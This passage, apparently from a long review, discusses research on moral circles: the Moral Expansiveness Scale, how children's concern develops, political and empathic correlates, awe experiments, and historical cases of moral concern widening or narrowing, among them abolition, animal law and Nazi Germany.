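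Both types probably exist. Law and colleagues found that people who valued nature over humans had stronger pro-environmental attitudes and, to a lesser extent, more bias against outgroups. The bias suggests that some people are like Karl. But if most people who put nature first were like him, one would expect valuing nature to come clearly at the expense of valuing humans, and the study found no consistent evidence of that. The MES also doesn't force trade-offs, so someone who ranks a reef above a foreigner on it would not necessarily let the foreigner die to save the reef.

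### When the order appears in childhood

Young children already show parts of this order. In *The developmental origins of moral concern*, Neldner, Crimston and colleagues (2018) tested 151 children aged 4 to 10 at a science museum. Each child placed 24 pictures on a mat with three circles. The inner circle was for things the child "really cared about", the middle for things they cared about a little, and the outer for things they did not care about at all. The pictures included family members, a child from another country, people in wheelchairs, bullies, pets, farm animals, trees and plates. The experimenter checked several times that the child remembered what each circle meant.

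Across the whole age range, children cared more about:

- family than other in-group members
- in-group members than outgroup members
- animals such as dolphins than animals such as beetles
- objects such as shoes than villains such as bullies

The researchers found no evidence that these four preferences changed with age. But with only about 20 children in each year group, they could have missed a gradual change.

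Other preferences changed with age. Younger children put humans (apart from villains) somewhat above other living things, and this gap was nearly three times as large among older children on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. The gap between pets and food animals was about two fifths smaller among older children. Older children also cared more about sick children, people in wheelchairs and trees, and less about cats and plates.

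The average level of concern was about the same across ages, but older children used the middle circle more, while younger children more often cared about something a lot or not at all. Older children were also more likely to give at least a little concern to any given entity, which is closer to the graded way adults answer the MES.

"Care" is not a specifically moral word, so a six-year-old might put a cat in the inner circle because cats are soft, and a bully in the outer one because bullies are horrible. Neldner and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity and liking could have affected the answers. They also gave each child six stickers and a chance to donate some, unobserved, to children who might not get any. Participants who cared more about humans other than villains donated slightly more, even after the researchers allowed for age (a correlation of .17). Concern for other living things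 did not predict donations (.02). The link between donations and care for humans is weak, but it suggests that the placements of humans reflect more than liking the pictures.

*How children and adults value different animal lives* points out that children may favor animals that resemble humans, whether or not they think those animals feel more. Dolphins are more like humans than beetles are, so the preference for dolphins over beetles could come from this resemblance or from a belief that dolphins feel more.

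Other research suggests that moral circles narrow in some respects as children grow up. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that asked children who is obliged to help. In one, children aged 5 to 10 heard about a child who had fallen or was hungry while a parent, a friend or a stranger stood by. The youngest generally thought any of the three had to help. In Germany and the United States, older children thought only the parent had to. Older children in India and Japan mostly still included friends and strangers, and those in Uganda were more likely to include them than younger ones.

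Distance also mattered less to younger children. In two American studies, they were more likely than older children and adults to say that a bystander had to help someone in need, whether that person was near or far. Younger children tended to mention how upset or badly hurt the person might be, while older ones tended to say that people can choose what they want to do.

These results are compatible with an early preference for family, because caring about someone is different from thinking that others must help them. A five-year-old can love her mother far more than a stranger and still believe that anyone who sees a child fall over should help. Marshall and colleagues also note that even the youngest children often distinguish between close and distant people, though less sharply than older children do.

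The two lines of research are consistent on animals. Marshall and colleagues write that younger children are more willing than older ones to see animals as worthy of help or protection, and Neldner and colleagues found a smaller gap between humans and other living things at younger ages. Children therefore seem to put family first from early on, while much of the gap between humans and the rest of nature develops later. Neldner and colleagues suggest that children may learn to regard humans as special. If so, what they learn could differ between cultures, which might be one reason why students around the world agree more about family than about forests.

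## Why are some people's moral circles wider than others'?

People with wide moral circles tend to value equality and nature, identify with humanity as a whole and score higher on tests of empathy. They are also slightly more likely to be left-leaning, female and trusting. None of these traits closely predicts the width of a person's circle. Nearly all the evidence is correlational, so researchers can't tell which, if either, produced the other: the trait or the wide circle. The main exceptions are short experiments, such as those in which people see something awe-inspiring.

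### Values and empathy

The table shows how MES scores correlated with scores on the older questionnaires in Crimston and colleagues' second and third studies. An asterisk marks correlations too small to distinguish from zero. Universalism values include equality, a world at peace and protecting the environment. "Weight" is how much a consideration counts when someone judges right and wrong.

| Trait | Second study (119 people) | Third study (289 people) |
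|---|---|---|
| Identification with all humanity | not measured | .39 |
| Feeling connected to nature | not measured | .39 |
| Universalism values | .36 | .38 |
| Weight on care | .26 | .28 |
| Empathic concern (feeling for others) | not measured | .24 |
| Perspective taking | not measured | .22 |
| Weight on fairness | .09* | .19 |
| Being moral as part of one's self-image | .12* | .26 |
| Weight on purity | −.24 | −.13 |
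| Weight on authority | −.27 | −.22 |
| Weight on loyalty | −.31 | −.10* |

The strongest correlations are partly due to the questionnaires overlapping. Someone who calls protecting the environment a guiding principle in life will probably also show some moral concern for a coral reef, so universalism values describe a wide moral circle more than they explain why someone has one. Even a correlation of .39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in how wide people's circles are.

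Empathy is a better candidate explanation, because the questions used to measure it aren't about forests or foreigners. But empathic concern accounts for only about 6% of the differences in how wide people's moral circles are, perhaps because someone who cries easily at other people's misfortunes can still feel nothing for a redwood.

People who put more weight on loyalty, authority and purity had smaller moral circles, as Crimston and colleagues had predicted. These principles help hold a group together, and people who value them may have less concern for those outside it. The result for loyalty is uncertain because the correlation was three times as strong in the smaller study as in the larger one.

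Han and Graham, in *Going in, moral, circles*, asked 426 students at a university in the southern United States to mark the outer limit of their moral circle. The width of the circle was again linked to these moral values and to political orientation. Students also had wider circles if being moral was central to their identity, or if they resolved moral dilemmas by appealing to general principles instead of self-interest or existing rules. About 85% of the students were women, and Han and Graham searched for the best set of predictors instead of testing one chosen beforehand, so the analysis is worth repeating on a different sample.

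### Age, sex, religion and politics

The first MES study, with 117 Americans, found no clear links between moral expansiveness and age (a correlation of −.09), religiosity (.09), economic conservatism (−.18) or social conservatism (−.04). Men and women had almost the same average score. However, a correlation in a sample of that size has to reach about .18 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed weak links.

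*Moral expansiveness around the world* (Kirkland, Crimston and colleagues, 2023) found some differences between groups in the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) answers of 6,665 students. Women averaged 46.2 points and men 44.8. Older students scored slightly higher. Students who were one standard deviation more economically conservative than average scored about one point lower, on a scale where individual scores had a standard deviation of 13. Social conservatism had no clear independent link to scores.

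Economic conservatism was also weakly related to the short form of the MES in *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, at −.15 among American adults and −.16 among Australian students. The first study's figure was similar (−.18), so it probably lacked a clear result because it had too few participants. Religion is harder to interpret because more religious people had somewhat wider circles in the American sample (.23), but not reliably in the Australian one (.05).

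### How liberals and conservatives divide their concern

The best-known work on politics and moral circles is *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, by Adam Waytz and four colleagues. They argued that liberals direct relatively more concern to large, loosely defined groups, and conservatives to smaller, closer ones. In surveys of more than 13,000 visitors to a research website, conservatism correlated negatively with universalism values (−.41) and positively with the importance people gave to national security (.46).

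Two smaller studies used the 16 rings that run from immediate family to all things in existence. The seventh ring is everyone in one's country and the ninth is everyone on all continents. Next come mammals, then wider sets of animals, then all living things, then natural things such as rocks.

In the first of these studies, 131 Americans divided 100 "moral units", representing a fixed total of empathy and generosity, among the rings. The rings did not overlap here, so units given to the extended family did not also go to the immediate family. Participants divided the units once as they personally do in daily life and once as they thought people ideally should.

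More conservative participants gave a larger share to humans (a correlation of .32 for their personal division and .26 for the ideal one). Waytz and colleagues also scored the overall spread by multiplying the units in each ring by the ring's number and adding the results. Scores could range from 100, for giving all 100 units to immediate family, to 1,600, for giving them all to the last ring, and an even division scored 850. More conservative participants had lower scores (a correlation of −.33). Since the ideal divisions looked much like the personal ones, liberals and conservatives both seem to think their own division is roughly right.

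A fixed budget exaggerates some differences. Suppose Ruth and Dan both love their children, but Ruth also cares about whales. To give the whales any units, she has to take them from someone else, even if caring about whales doesn't make her love her children less. Waytz and colleagues therefore ran a second study in which 263 people could give any amount to any ring. Conservatives still gave a larger share to humans, but the correlation between conservatism and that share fell to .14. Ideology accounted for about 10% of the variation in shares with a fixed budget, but only 2% without one.

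The researchers also concluded that liberals and conservatives do not differ in their total amount of concern, because ideology was unrelated to the total units that people gave (a correlation of .04). The evidence for this is weak because participants' totals ranged from 10 to 10<sup>53</sup>, and one number that large outweighs everyone else's answers. That would explain why the correlations for total units, units for humans and units for nonhumans were all .04. The researchers got the same pattern after removing the most extreme participant, but the next-largest answer could have had the same effect. Analyzing the logarithms of the totals would have been a better test.

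The two ring studies included only 36 and 42 conservatives. As a check, Waytz and colleagues looked at nationally representative American data from the World Values Survey, where conservatives again favored family over friends, the nation over the world and humans over nonhumans. Results from Western Europe, Canada and Australia were similar, but those from Eastern Europe varied more. All of this evidence is correlational, so ideology might shape people's concern, concern might shape their ideology, or an early temperament might influence both.

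### Do liberals care more about rocks than about their families?

Many people have drawn this conclusion by misreading two heat maps in the first ring study, in which the bright patch is far from the center for liberals and close to it for conservatives. The maps show which ring participants clicked on when asked what best represented the extent of their moral circle, which was a separate question from how they spent their 100 units. Han and Graham, who used the same 16 options, describe the answer as the circle's outer limit. Someone who clicks on the ring for rocks is therefore saying that their concern reaches as far as rocks and also includes family, strangers and animals.

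The mistake is easy to make because the paper's caption describes the maps as indicating "highest moral allocation". The brightest color also stands for 20 units on the liberal map but 12 on the conservative one, so readers can't compare the maps directly by color.

The other results don't support the claim either. The more liberal participants were, the closer they came to dividing their units equally between humans and nonhumans, but an equal split is not a preference for nonhumans. In a separate sample of 3,364 people, conservatives reported more love for their families, but the correlation was .065, which accounts for about 0.4% of the variation.

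The misreading is partly right, since liberals gave a smaller share of a fixed budget to humans. But Waytz and colleagues combined the nine human rings in that analysis, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from family and how much from acquaintances or strangers.

### Trust and inequality

Crimston and colleagues suggested that people may extend their concern further once their own basic needs are met. If so, people in richer countries should have wider moral circles. Kirkland and colleagues studied 41 university samples from 36 countries and found that MES scores were unrelated to national income, general prosperity, democracy or homicide rates. Differences between countries accounted for only about 4% of the variation in scores. Students may be comfortable even in poor countries, so the idea might still hold for people who struggle to buy food.

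The clearer links were between people in the same country. The figures below appear to be the change in MES points for each standard deviation of the trait:

- Agreeing that one completely trusts most other people: +0.88
- Seeing a large gap between the country's richest and poorest: −0.53
- Seeing a breakdown in the social fabric, such as a lack of shared moral standards: −0.36

These effects are very small, each less than the one point a participant adds by moving a single entity up one zone. Kirkland and colleagues measured trust with a single statement, which probably made its link with the MES look weaker than it is, but the link would be small even if it were twice as strong as measured. Believing that the country's leaders were illegitimate or ineffective had no clear link with the size of a person's moral circle.

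Students in countries with higher actual inequality did not have reliably smaller circles either. Inequality was measured with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same income to 1 when one person has all of it. The margin of error leaves room for a reduction of at most about 0.7 points per standard deviation increase in the coefficient. Students' scores were related to their answers to the simple question about the gap between rich and poor, but not to their own estimates of how wealth was distributed.

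Kirkland and colleagues propose that people who see more inequality trust others less, and that low trust narrows their moral circles. A statistical model fits this sequence, but the researchers acknowledge that the reverse is possible, and that caring about more beings could make people more trusting and more aware of inequality. In countries where students on average saw more inequality, moral circles were, if anything, slightly wider, though this difference could be due to chance. The finding therefore gives little reason to expect that reducing inequality would widen a whole country's moral circles.

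### Attachment to one's own group

Attachment to one's own community or nation can go with a wider or narrower moral circle, depending on the kind of attachment. *Group Identity, Moral Expansiveness, and Generosity Across 69 Countries* examines this in 51,404 adults. People with a stronger sense of belonging had wider moral circles, while those higher in collective narcissism, the belief that one's group is exceptional but doesn't get the recognition it deserves, had narrower ones. Identifying with one's nation made no clear difference.

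For example, a woman who feels at home in her village may find it easy to welcome a refugee. Her neighbor, who thinks the whole world disrespects their country, may see the same refugee as another insult. Both might say they love their country, which could be why national identification alone predicts so little.

Participants also divided a fixed amount between themselves, a national charity and an international one. Those with wider circles kept less and gave more to both charities, so their concern for foreigners did not come at their compatriots' expense. Older people, women, people on the left and people who saw themselves as higher in social status had wider circles, which broadly matches the student data. In a sample this large, even a correlation of .02 could be statistically significant, so these results are better evidence of whether the links are positive or negative than of how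 strong they are. All the links, including the one with generosity, are correlational.

### What changes a circle in the short term

Small changes in how people think about a question can alter their answers, as in Laham's include-or-exclude tasks. Meat-eaters also see less moral value in a cow when they are about to eat beef, according to earlier research that Crimston and colleagues cite. Nothing about the cow has changed, so they seem to be adjusting their view of it to feel more comfortable eating the meat.

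The most detailed experiments on widening the circle concern awe, the feeling of meeting something so vast that it challenges your usual view of the world. In *Awe promotes moral expansiveness via the small-self*, Song, Klebl and Bastian found that people who often feel awe have somewhat wider circles (correlations of .26 and .17 in two samples). In the sample where they also measured compassion, the link was no longer clear once they accounted for compassion. They then ran three experiments in which they randomly assigned people to an awe-inspiring experience or a more ordinary one, then asked them to rate their moral concern for a range of entities from 1 to 7.

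| Participants | Awe | Comparison | Average concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 Australian students | Video of violent storms, or of colored droplets colliding in slow motion | Video of a man making a countertop | 4.60 (storms) and 4.43 (droplets), against 4.33 |
| 213 American adults | Video of forests and mountains | Video about trail markers in a forest | 4.55, against 4.39 |
| 125 Australian students | Virtual-reality view of Earth from space | Studying a model globe | 4.94, against 4.34 |

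All the videos meant to inspire awe did so, but neither video experiment produced a clear difference in moral concern. The virtual-reality experience produced a clear difference of half a standard deviation. The average effect across all three experiments was 0.26 standard deviations, with a margin of error from 0.05 to 0.47.

Because participants were randomly assigned, the virtual-reality experience itself probably raised ratings, but it is less certain that awe was the reason. The virtual-reality group wore headsets and listened to a stirring Icelandic rock song, while the comparison group counted lines of latitude and longitude on a globe. The difference in ratings could have come from novelty, music or having a better time. Song and colleagues did not give the comparison group headsets because virtual reality would probably inspire some awe whatever it showed. That is a reasonable concern,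 but the other explanations remain possible.

They also report that people who felt more awe tended to feel more connected to "a greater whole", and that those who felt more connected expressed more moral concern. This pattern is correlational even though it comes from experiments, because the experiments did not randomly assign how much awe viewers of the same video felt. Some people may just rate every feeling highly. The published regression coefficients for the two video experiments are also almost identical, which suggests a copying error, so the detailed analysis of those experiments deserves some caution.

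Participants answered within minutes of the experience, and the researchers did not follow up with them later, so the effect may not have lasted. Awe also doesn't always make people kinder. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which threatening forms of awe made people with low self-esteem less inclined to help others.

### People who help strangers at great cost

Most participants in these studies had done nothing unusual for anyone outside their circle. In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) studied some people who had, comparing 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists with 176 similar members of the general public. Effective altruists belong to a movement committed to helping others impartially and doing as much good as possible with available resources.

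Both groups of altruists had higher MES scores than the general public. They showed more concern for animals such as chimpanzees and for every category of people, including villains, except family and friends. Effective altruists also showed more concern for animals such as chickens and fish. Neither group differed from the public in concern for plants or natural places.

Organ donors and effective altruists differed in how much concern they had for family and friends. Organ donors had as much as the general public did, which shows that a person can care unusually deeply about strangers without caring less about people close to them. Effective altruists had less. They were also about one standard deviation more willing than either other group to accept harming a few people to benefit many. An effective altruist may therefore include someone in their moral circle and still accept harming that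 person if it would help enough others.

The study also complicates the earlier finding that more loyal people tend to have smaller moral circles. Organ donors scored lower than the public on one loyalty questionnaire but higher on another, which asked about loyalty to one's group separately from loyalty to family. In all three samples, people who scored higher on this kind of group loyalty were more in favor of helping others regardless of distance, possibly because they think of their group as including a great many people.

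The width of people's moral circles predicted where they directed help better than how much they gave. In one task, participants chose 16 times between a charity that saves lives and one that does less good, knowing that one of their choices would direct a real dollar. Effective altruists with higher MES scores chose the more effective charity more often. The dollar cost participants nothing, so the task measured their priorities, not their willingness to sacrifice. Effective altruists' scores were unrelated to how much time or money they said they gave in everyday life. Among the general public, people with wider circles reported giving slightly more money, though chance could explain this link (.14).

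Law and colleagues' donors made a real sacrifice, so their results support the link between the MES and stated willingness to give a kidney in Crimston and colleagues' second study. But Law and colleagues measured the donors' moral circles after they had donated. Giving a kidney to a stranger might itself widen a person's moral circle. To find out, researchers would have to test donors before and after surgery.

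## Have moral circles widened or narrowed through history?

Moral circles have widened in some directions and narrowed in others. Since the late 18th century, governments across the world have outlawed slavery, given women rights that only men used to have, and passed laws against cruelty to animals. In the same period, some states stripped groups of people of protections they already had, and many people in the West stopped thinking of gods and dead ancestors as beings they could wrong. It is hard to say whether moral circles have grown overall, because the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) dates only from 2016 and two attempts to measure moral concern in old books found opposite trends.

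### The case for widening

The abolition of slavery is probably the strongest example of a widening moral circle. In 1750, slavery was legal in most of the world. Britain banned its slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 Parliament passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire. The United States followed in 1865, Brazil in 1888 and Mauritania, the last country to abolish slavery, in 1981. Under the British law, however, Parliament paid slave owners £20 million in compensation and gave nothing to the roughly 800,000 people they had enslaved, most of whom had to keep working for their former owners, largely unpaid, until 1838.

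Women gained legal standing more slowly. Under the English doctrine of coverture, a wife had almost no legal existence apart from her husband, who generally controlled her property and earnings. Parliament let married women own property in their own right in 1882. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893, the United States in 1920 and Switzerland in 1971. This example doesn't fit the image of a growing circle very well, because a man could put his wife at the center of his moral circle and still think she should not own property. The main change was in how people thought they should treat women.

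Britain passed one of the first national laws against animal cruelty in 1822, covering horses, cattle and sheep. Parliament added dogs and banned bull-baiting in 1835. In 2022, it passed a law creating a committee to review whether ministers consider the welfare of sentient animals, including octopuses and lobsters, when they make policy.

Crimston and colleagues began their 2016 paper on the Moral Expansiveness Scale (MES) with two newer examples, the rights of great apes in Spain and the legal personhood of a river in New Zealand. Both are real, but people often describe them as more complete than they were.

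On June 25, 2008, a committee of the Spanish parliament approved a resolution in favor of basic rights for chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. According to Rainforest Rescue's *Spain pass a law to protect great apes now*, it was a *proposición no de ley*, a type of motion that does not change the law, so the headline of Discover's *Spain Gives Great Apes Legal Rights* was an overstatement. Discover expected a law by June 2009, but Projeto GAP's *Spain seeks ground-breaking law for great apes* recounts that Spain was soon in a financial crisis and members of parliament never followed up. Casal (2022), in *Great Apes Rights, 30 years after*, wrote that there was still no such law. The apes' rights were still at the planning stage in October 2025, when a Spanish ministry launched a new proposal, the "Jane Goodall Law" (AnimaNaturalis, *Spain advances pioneering 'Jane Goodall Law'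 to grant rights to Great Apes*, 2025).

The Whanganui River became a legal person in stages. Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river, signed an outline agreement with the Crown on August 30, 2012, according to the New Zealand Government's *Whanganui River Deed of Settlement Summary* (2014). The full deed of settlement followed on August 5, 2014, and the New Zealand Parliament's *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* received assent on March 20, 2017. Crimston and colleagues dated the river's personhood to 2012, but only the outline agreement was signed that year.

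Under the New Zealand Government's 2014 deed, *Ruruku Whakatupua Te Mana o Te Awa Tupua*, the Whanganui River has "the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person". Companies are legal persons too, and few people care about a company for its own sake, so this status alone doesn't show that New Zealanders feel moral concern for the river itself. The settlement also resolved the iwi's historical claims against the Crown, so it was partly a matter of justice between people. The iwi had included the river in their moral circle for generations, and Parliament was adopting part of their view. Their spokesperson, Gerrard Albert, said that they had "always viewed the river as a single living being", in Scoop's *Hundreds celebrate signing of Whanganui River Settlement*.

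### Singer's and Pinker's explanations

In *The Expanding Circle*, Singer argues that moral circles widen because reasoning takes people further than they meant to go. He compares it to stepping onto an escalator without being able to see the top. Suppose a farmer argues that her village should let her draw more water because her children are thirsty. Her reason applies equally to any thirsty child, including one in the next village, even though she only meant to get water for her own. Once somebody points this out, she has to accept the wider claim, find a relevant difference between the children or stop giving reasons.

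If Singer is right, moral concern should widen where people argue openly, and the widening should be hard to reverse once they have noticed that a distinction is arbitrary. Concern should also stop at sentient beings, which excludes rivers. Practice might lag far behind. In 2016, Singer called the fully universal point of view "still a long way from acceptance on the level of practice" (quoted in *On the Post-Enlightenment Evolution of Moral Universalism*, Jetter 2024).

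The psychologist Steven Pinker also gives reasoning a role, but ties it to changes in how people live. *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) argues that violence has declined over the centuries for several reasons. Strong states punished people who attacked their neighbors. Trade gave people a reason to keep foreigners alive. Cheap books and rising literacy helped readers imagine the lives of people unlike themselves, as many did when they read *Uncle Tom's Cabin* (1852), Harriet Beecher Stowe's novel about slavery. On this account, concern should widen or shrink as trade, literacy and order do. The account gives less reason to expect concern for animals such as chickens, which cannot trade, although people have written sympathetic novels about animals too.

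Some historical facts count against both explanations. The Atlantic slave trade was large and profitable, so trade can depend on excluding people as well as encourage including them. Germany had high literacy, extensive foreign trade and a famous tradition of moral philosophy when the Nazis took power in 1933. The 20th century makes it hard to accept without qualification Pinker's 2018 claim that, since people can sympathize with others, "nothing can prevent the circle of sympathy from expanding".

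### The case for narrowing

In *The Narrowing Circle*, the writer Gwern argues that the usual story of a widening moral circle ignores everything that has dropped out of it. Many ancient Greeks believed they could wrong a god. In Herodotus, for example, the god Pan meets a messenger on the road and complains that the Athenians have neglected him, and they make amends. Today, Gwern observes, even believers rarely let a sacred place stop a profitable building project.

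The dead have lost standing too. William of Wykeham, a bishop, founded New College, Oxford, in 1379, chiefly so that its members, including ten chaplains, three clerks and sixteen choristers, would pray for his soul. The college has flourished, but the prayers have dwindled to two a year, according to Richard Dawkins, a fellow of the college whom Gwern quotes. Gwern also points out that English common law limits how long the dead can control their property, and that people have ground up Egyptian mummies to make paint.

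Animals are a more doubtful case. Gwern mentions medieval courts that tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. A court that tries a rat treats it as a moral agent, not as a moral patient. Some French courts hanged pigs for killing children, so being treated as moral agents presumably did not benefit those pigs. Still, acquittal gave rats a kind of legal protection that rats in modern warehouses lack.

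Other examples went back and forth. Early Roman law required a father to kill a badly deformed newborn. Imperial Rome eventually banned infanticide, but the ban had little effect. According to Gwern, courts in parts of northern Europe rarely used torture before Roman rule, used it extensively under Rome, gave it up afterwards, resumed it when rulers revived Roman law, and then abandoned it again. Someone who looked only at the last 300 years would see steady progress.

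The main objection is that many of these changes are in people's factual beliefs, not in their morals. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis, who argued that people make no moral advance when they stop executing witches because they no longer believe in them. By the same logic, someone who stops leaving food for dead relatives because they no longer believe the dead can eat it has not become less caring. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle*, a reply to Gwern written for effective altruists, similarly suggests that gods and ancestors "disappeared from the map" when people stopped believing in them.

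If a change in factual belief doesn't count as narrowing, however, it shouldn't count as widening either. Concern for animals has grown partly because people changed their beliefs about facts, such as how much a fish can feel. The objection is also weaker in Wykeham's case. His successors do not doubt that he existed, or that he gave the money in exchange for prayers. They may think that he can no longer benefit, but people often keep promises to a dying parent without expecting the parent to know.

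### How a group can lose its standing

Jews in Germany lost their standing for reasons unrelated to whether people believed they existed. By 1871, German law had removed formal restrictions based on citizens' religion. About 100,000 Jewish soldiers served in the German forces in the First World War, and around 12,000 died. When the Nazis took power in 1933, roughly half a million Jews lived in Germany, many from families that had been there for centuries.

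The government took away their rights step by step:

- In April 1933, it dismissed most Jewish civil servants, with an exemption for front-line veterans that it withdrew in 1935.
- In September 1935, the Nuremberg Laws denied Jews full citizenship and banned marriage between Jews and non-Jewish Germans.
- In November 1938, after mobs and Nazi paramilitaries had attacked synagogues, homes and shops across the country, the government expelled the remaining Jewish children from state schools.
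- In November 1941, it decreed that Jews lost their nationality and property when they left the country, including when the police deported them.
- In July 1943, it removed Jews from the protection of the courts and left the police to punish them.

By the end of the war, the Nazis and their collaborators had murdered about six million European Jews, including at least 160,000 from Germany.

In April 1933, Germany's Nazi government banned slaughter without stunning, which outlawed the kosher method. That November, it passed one of the most comprehensive animal protection laws of its time. In 1942, it forbade Jews to keep pets. The government widened legal protection for animals while destroying it for the people it persecuted, and it used animal protection to help persecute them. This is strong evidence against the idea that the moral circle grows or shrinks evenly.

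The German case also counts against the idea that people cannot go back once they have seen that a distinction is arbitrary. It counts less if many Germans had never accepted Jews as equals, because attitudes would then have changed less than the law did. That is probably true of some Germans, but it means that 60 years of legal equality had not secured the inclusion it seemed to represent, and the same could be true of other legal landmarks.

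### Laws, attitudes and animal numbers

Laws can change before public opinion does. The US Supreme Court struck down state bans on interracial marriage in 1967, but in a Gallup poll the following year only 20% of Americans approved of marriages between Black and white people. By 2021, 94% did. A historian who relied on the law alone would date the change in attitudes decades too early. The polls are good evidence that attitudes widened, because Gallup had asked much the same question since 1958, when 4% approved.

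A law can also stay in place while officials stop honoring it, so a list of constitutional amendments can miss a loss of rights. The US Constitution has prohibited racial discrimination in voting since 1870, but in Louisiana the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to about 1,300 in 1904, after the state introduced new restrictions such as literacy and property tests.

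Animal law is an even poorer guide to how people treat animals. The United States passed its Animal Welfare Act in 1966, but the act does not cover animals raised for food. According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the number of land animals slaughtered for food each year, mostly chickens, rose from around 8 billion in 1961 to more than 80 billion in the early 2020s. The number per person roughly quadrupled.

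*The Moral Circle is not a Circle* argues that factory farming probably did not narrow the moral circle, because farmed animals were already well outside it. This is reasonable if the circle consists of attitudes. A shopper who buys cheap chicken doesn't necessarily care less about chickens than her grandmother did, who may have killed them without a second thought. But it also means that attitudes could have improved while the total harm increased many times over. Legal protection seems to come more easily when people have to give up little for it. For example, few Spanish voters would have to change their diet to protect gorillas.

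The choice of examples also reflects the values of the people choosing them. People today cite abolition and votes for women as progress because they approve of them, and few count the decline of prayers for the dead as a narrowing. Whether a change counts as a narrowing can also depend on who is thought to have moral standing. Someone who believes that an embryo is a moral patient will see legal abortion as a large narrowing, while someone who does not believe this will not.

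Blunden and Lane (2024), in *Vindicating universalism*, ask how anyone can justify such judgments when the standards behind them come from a particular history and culture. They discuss the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Philip Kitcher, who try to avoid arguing in a circle by looking only at how a change came about, for example whether the people affected had a say. That test favors abolition over the Nuremberg Laws without assuming that wider is better. It is much harder to apply to chickens, rivers or gods, which cannot take part in the discussion.

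### Measuring concern in old books

Since nobody can give a questionnaire to the dead, researchers have looked for moral concern in what they wrote. Leach, Kitchin and Sutton (2023), in *Word embeddings reveal growing moral concern for people, animals and the environment*, analyzed English books from the 1830s to the 1990s. They used models trained on Google's collection of digitized books, which contains about 6% of all books ever published. Such a model turns each word into a list of numbers, so that words people use in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers then scored 84 words, such as "sister", "foreigner", "pig" and "forest", in each decade:

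concern score = average similarity to 18 concern words − average similarity to 11 indifference words

The concern words included "compassion" and "help", and the indifference words included "apathy" and "neglect". The scores look sensible overall. Family words averaged 1.48, in-group words 0.80, animals 0.62, marginalized people 0.29, the environment 0.26 and outgroups −0.49.

Scores rose over time (a coefficient of .12, with a margin of error from .05 to .18). If this coefficient is the change for each standard deviation of time, as is usual, scores rose by about 0.4 points over 160 years, a modest increase equal to about a fifth of the gap between family and outgroups. Scores for marginalized people, such as "pauper", "Jew" and "disabled", rose faster than those for family and in-group members. Scores for the other categories taken together also rose (.08). The trend remained when Leach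 and colleagues allowed for increasingly positive language about these entities, and it also appeared in fiction and in a separate collection of American texts.

Some of the word choices are questionable. A reformer's complaint that the country neglects its orphans expresses concern, but the word "neglect" would push the score toward indifference. The list of marginalized people includes "elderly" and "disabled", and 20th-century books contain many references to care for the elderly and help for the disabled. Some of these references express compassion, but others are the ordinary vocabulary of hospitals and welfare offices.

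The economist Michael Jetter reached the opposite conclusion from 15 million books published between 1800 and 2000 in American English, British English, French, Spanish, German and Italian. Jetter counted words from a standard dictionary of moral language. Words about care, harm and fairness counted as universal, because those values can apply to anybody, and words about loyalty and authority counted as communal. The measure is then:

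net universalism = % of universal words − % of communal words

It fell in all six by two to three standard deviations. In American English, universal words fell from 0.39% of all words in the first decade of the 19th century to 0.33% in the last decade of the 20th, while communal words rose from 0.65% to 0.72%. Communal language also rose in British English, French and Spanish, but stayed roughly flat in German and Italian. The published version, Jetter (2026), reports the same pattern in Chinese, Russian and Hebrew books.

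Net universalism rose again in the second half of the 20th century in American English, British English, French and Italian. Jetter suggests this is why people alive today feel that the moral circle is expanding.

Jetter also tested the idea that reason widens concern, using the frequency of words such as "because" and "effect" to measure reasoning. In years when these words became more common, so did both universal and communal words, by almost the same proportion. Communal words were generally more common to begin with, which is probably why the net figure fell. This is a problem for the view that reasoning only widens concern, since people can also reason carefully about how to defend their own group. But the measure is crude, because words like "because" are also common in texts unrelated to moral concern, such as chemistry textbooks.

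The dictionary is crude as well. Its communal list includes everyday words such as "group" and "control", which could become more common as writers discuss committees and experiments more often. Jetter found the same decline in fiction, so scientific writing cannot be the whole explanation. More basically, the counts do not show whom the words are about. "Protect" counts as universal even when a writer wants to protect the nation from immigrants.

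Both results may therefore be correct. Writers could devote a smaller share of their words to care and fairness while using words of concern more often for people they used to ignore. The study by Leach and colleagues is more relevant to who is in the circle because it names the entities. Neither study shows what people who did not write books thought.

*Text-based inference of moral sentiment change* (2020) uses a related method to trace attitudes toward ideas such as slavery and democracy over centuries. This could help show when writers turned against slavery, but people can oppose a practice without caring about its victims. Some white Americans opposed the spread of slavery mainly because they did not want to compete with slave labor.

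### What supports or reverses inclusion

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain both the widening and narrowing of moral circles by arguing that evolution gave people a flexible psychology that responds to conditions. They reject the view that evolution has made humans too tribal for lasting concern for outsiders. Some water fleas have a comparable flexibility in their bodies, growing protective spines when the water contains traces of a predator.

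According to Buchanan and Powell, people become more exclusive when their surroundings suggest that outsiders are dangerous. The signs include violence between groups, infectious disease, competition for scarce resources and a lack of institutions that let strangers cooperate safely. When a society has enough food, good public health and reliable courts, people can be more inclusive. These conditions make inclusion possible, but people still have to argue for it, organize and build institutions that protect it.

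Buchanan and Powell's theory also explains how leaders can narrow a circle on purpose, by persuading people that they face a threat, whether or not it is real. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to rats and blamed them for spreading typhus, using the signals of disease and danger that the theory says people respond to. Inclusion is therefore much easier to reverse on this theory than on Singer's. Gwern makes a similar argument about treason, suggesting that the United States stopped executing traitors because it became too secure to fear them, and would start again under a serious threat.

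Some psychological experiments fit the theory. In their 2018 review, Crimston and colleagues cite research in which competition over scarce resources made people more biased against outgroups, and reminders of death made them more likely to exclude outsiders. The research on reminders of death is shaky, because 21 laboratories later failed to reproduce a classic finding of this kind (*Many Labs 4*, 2022).

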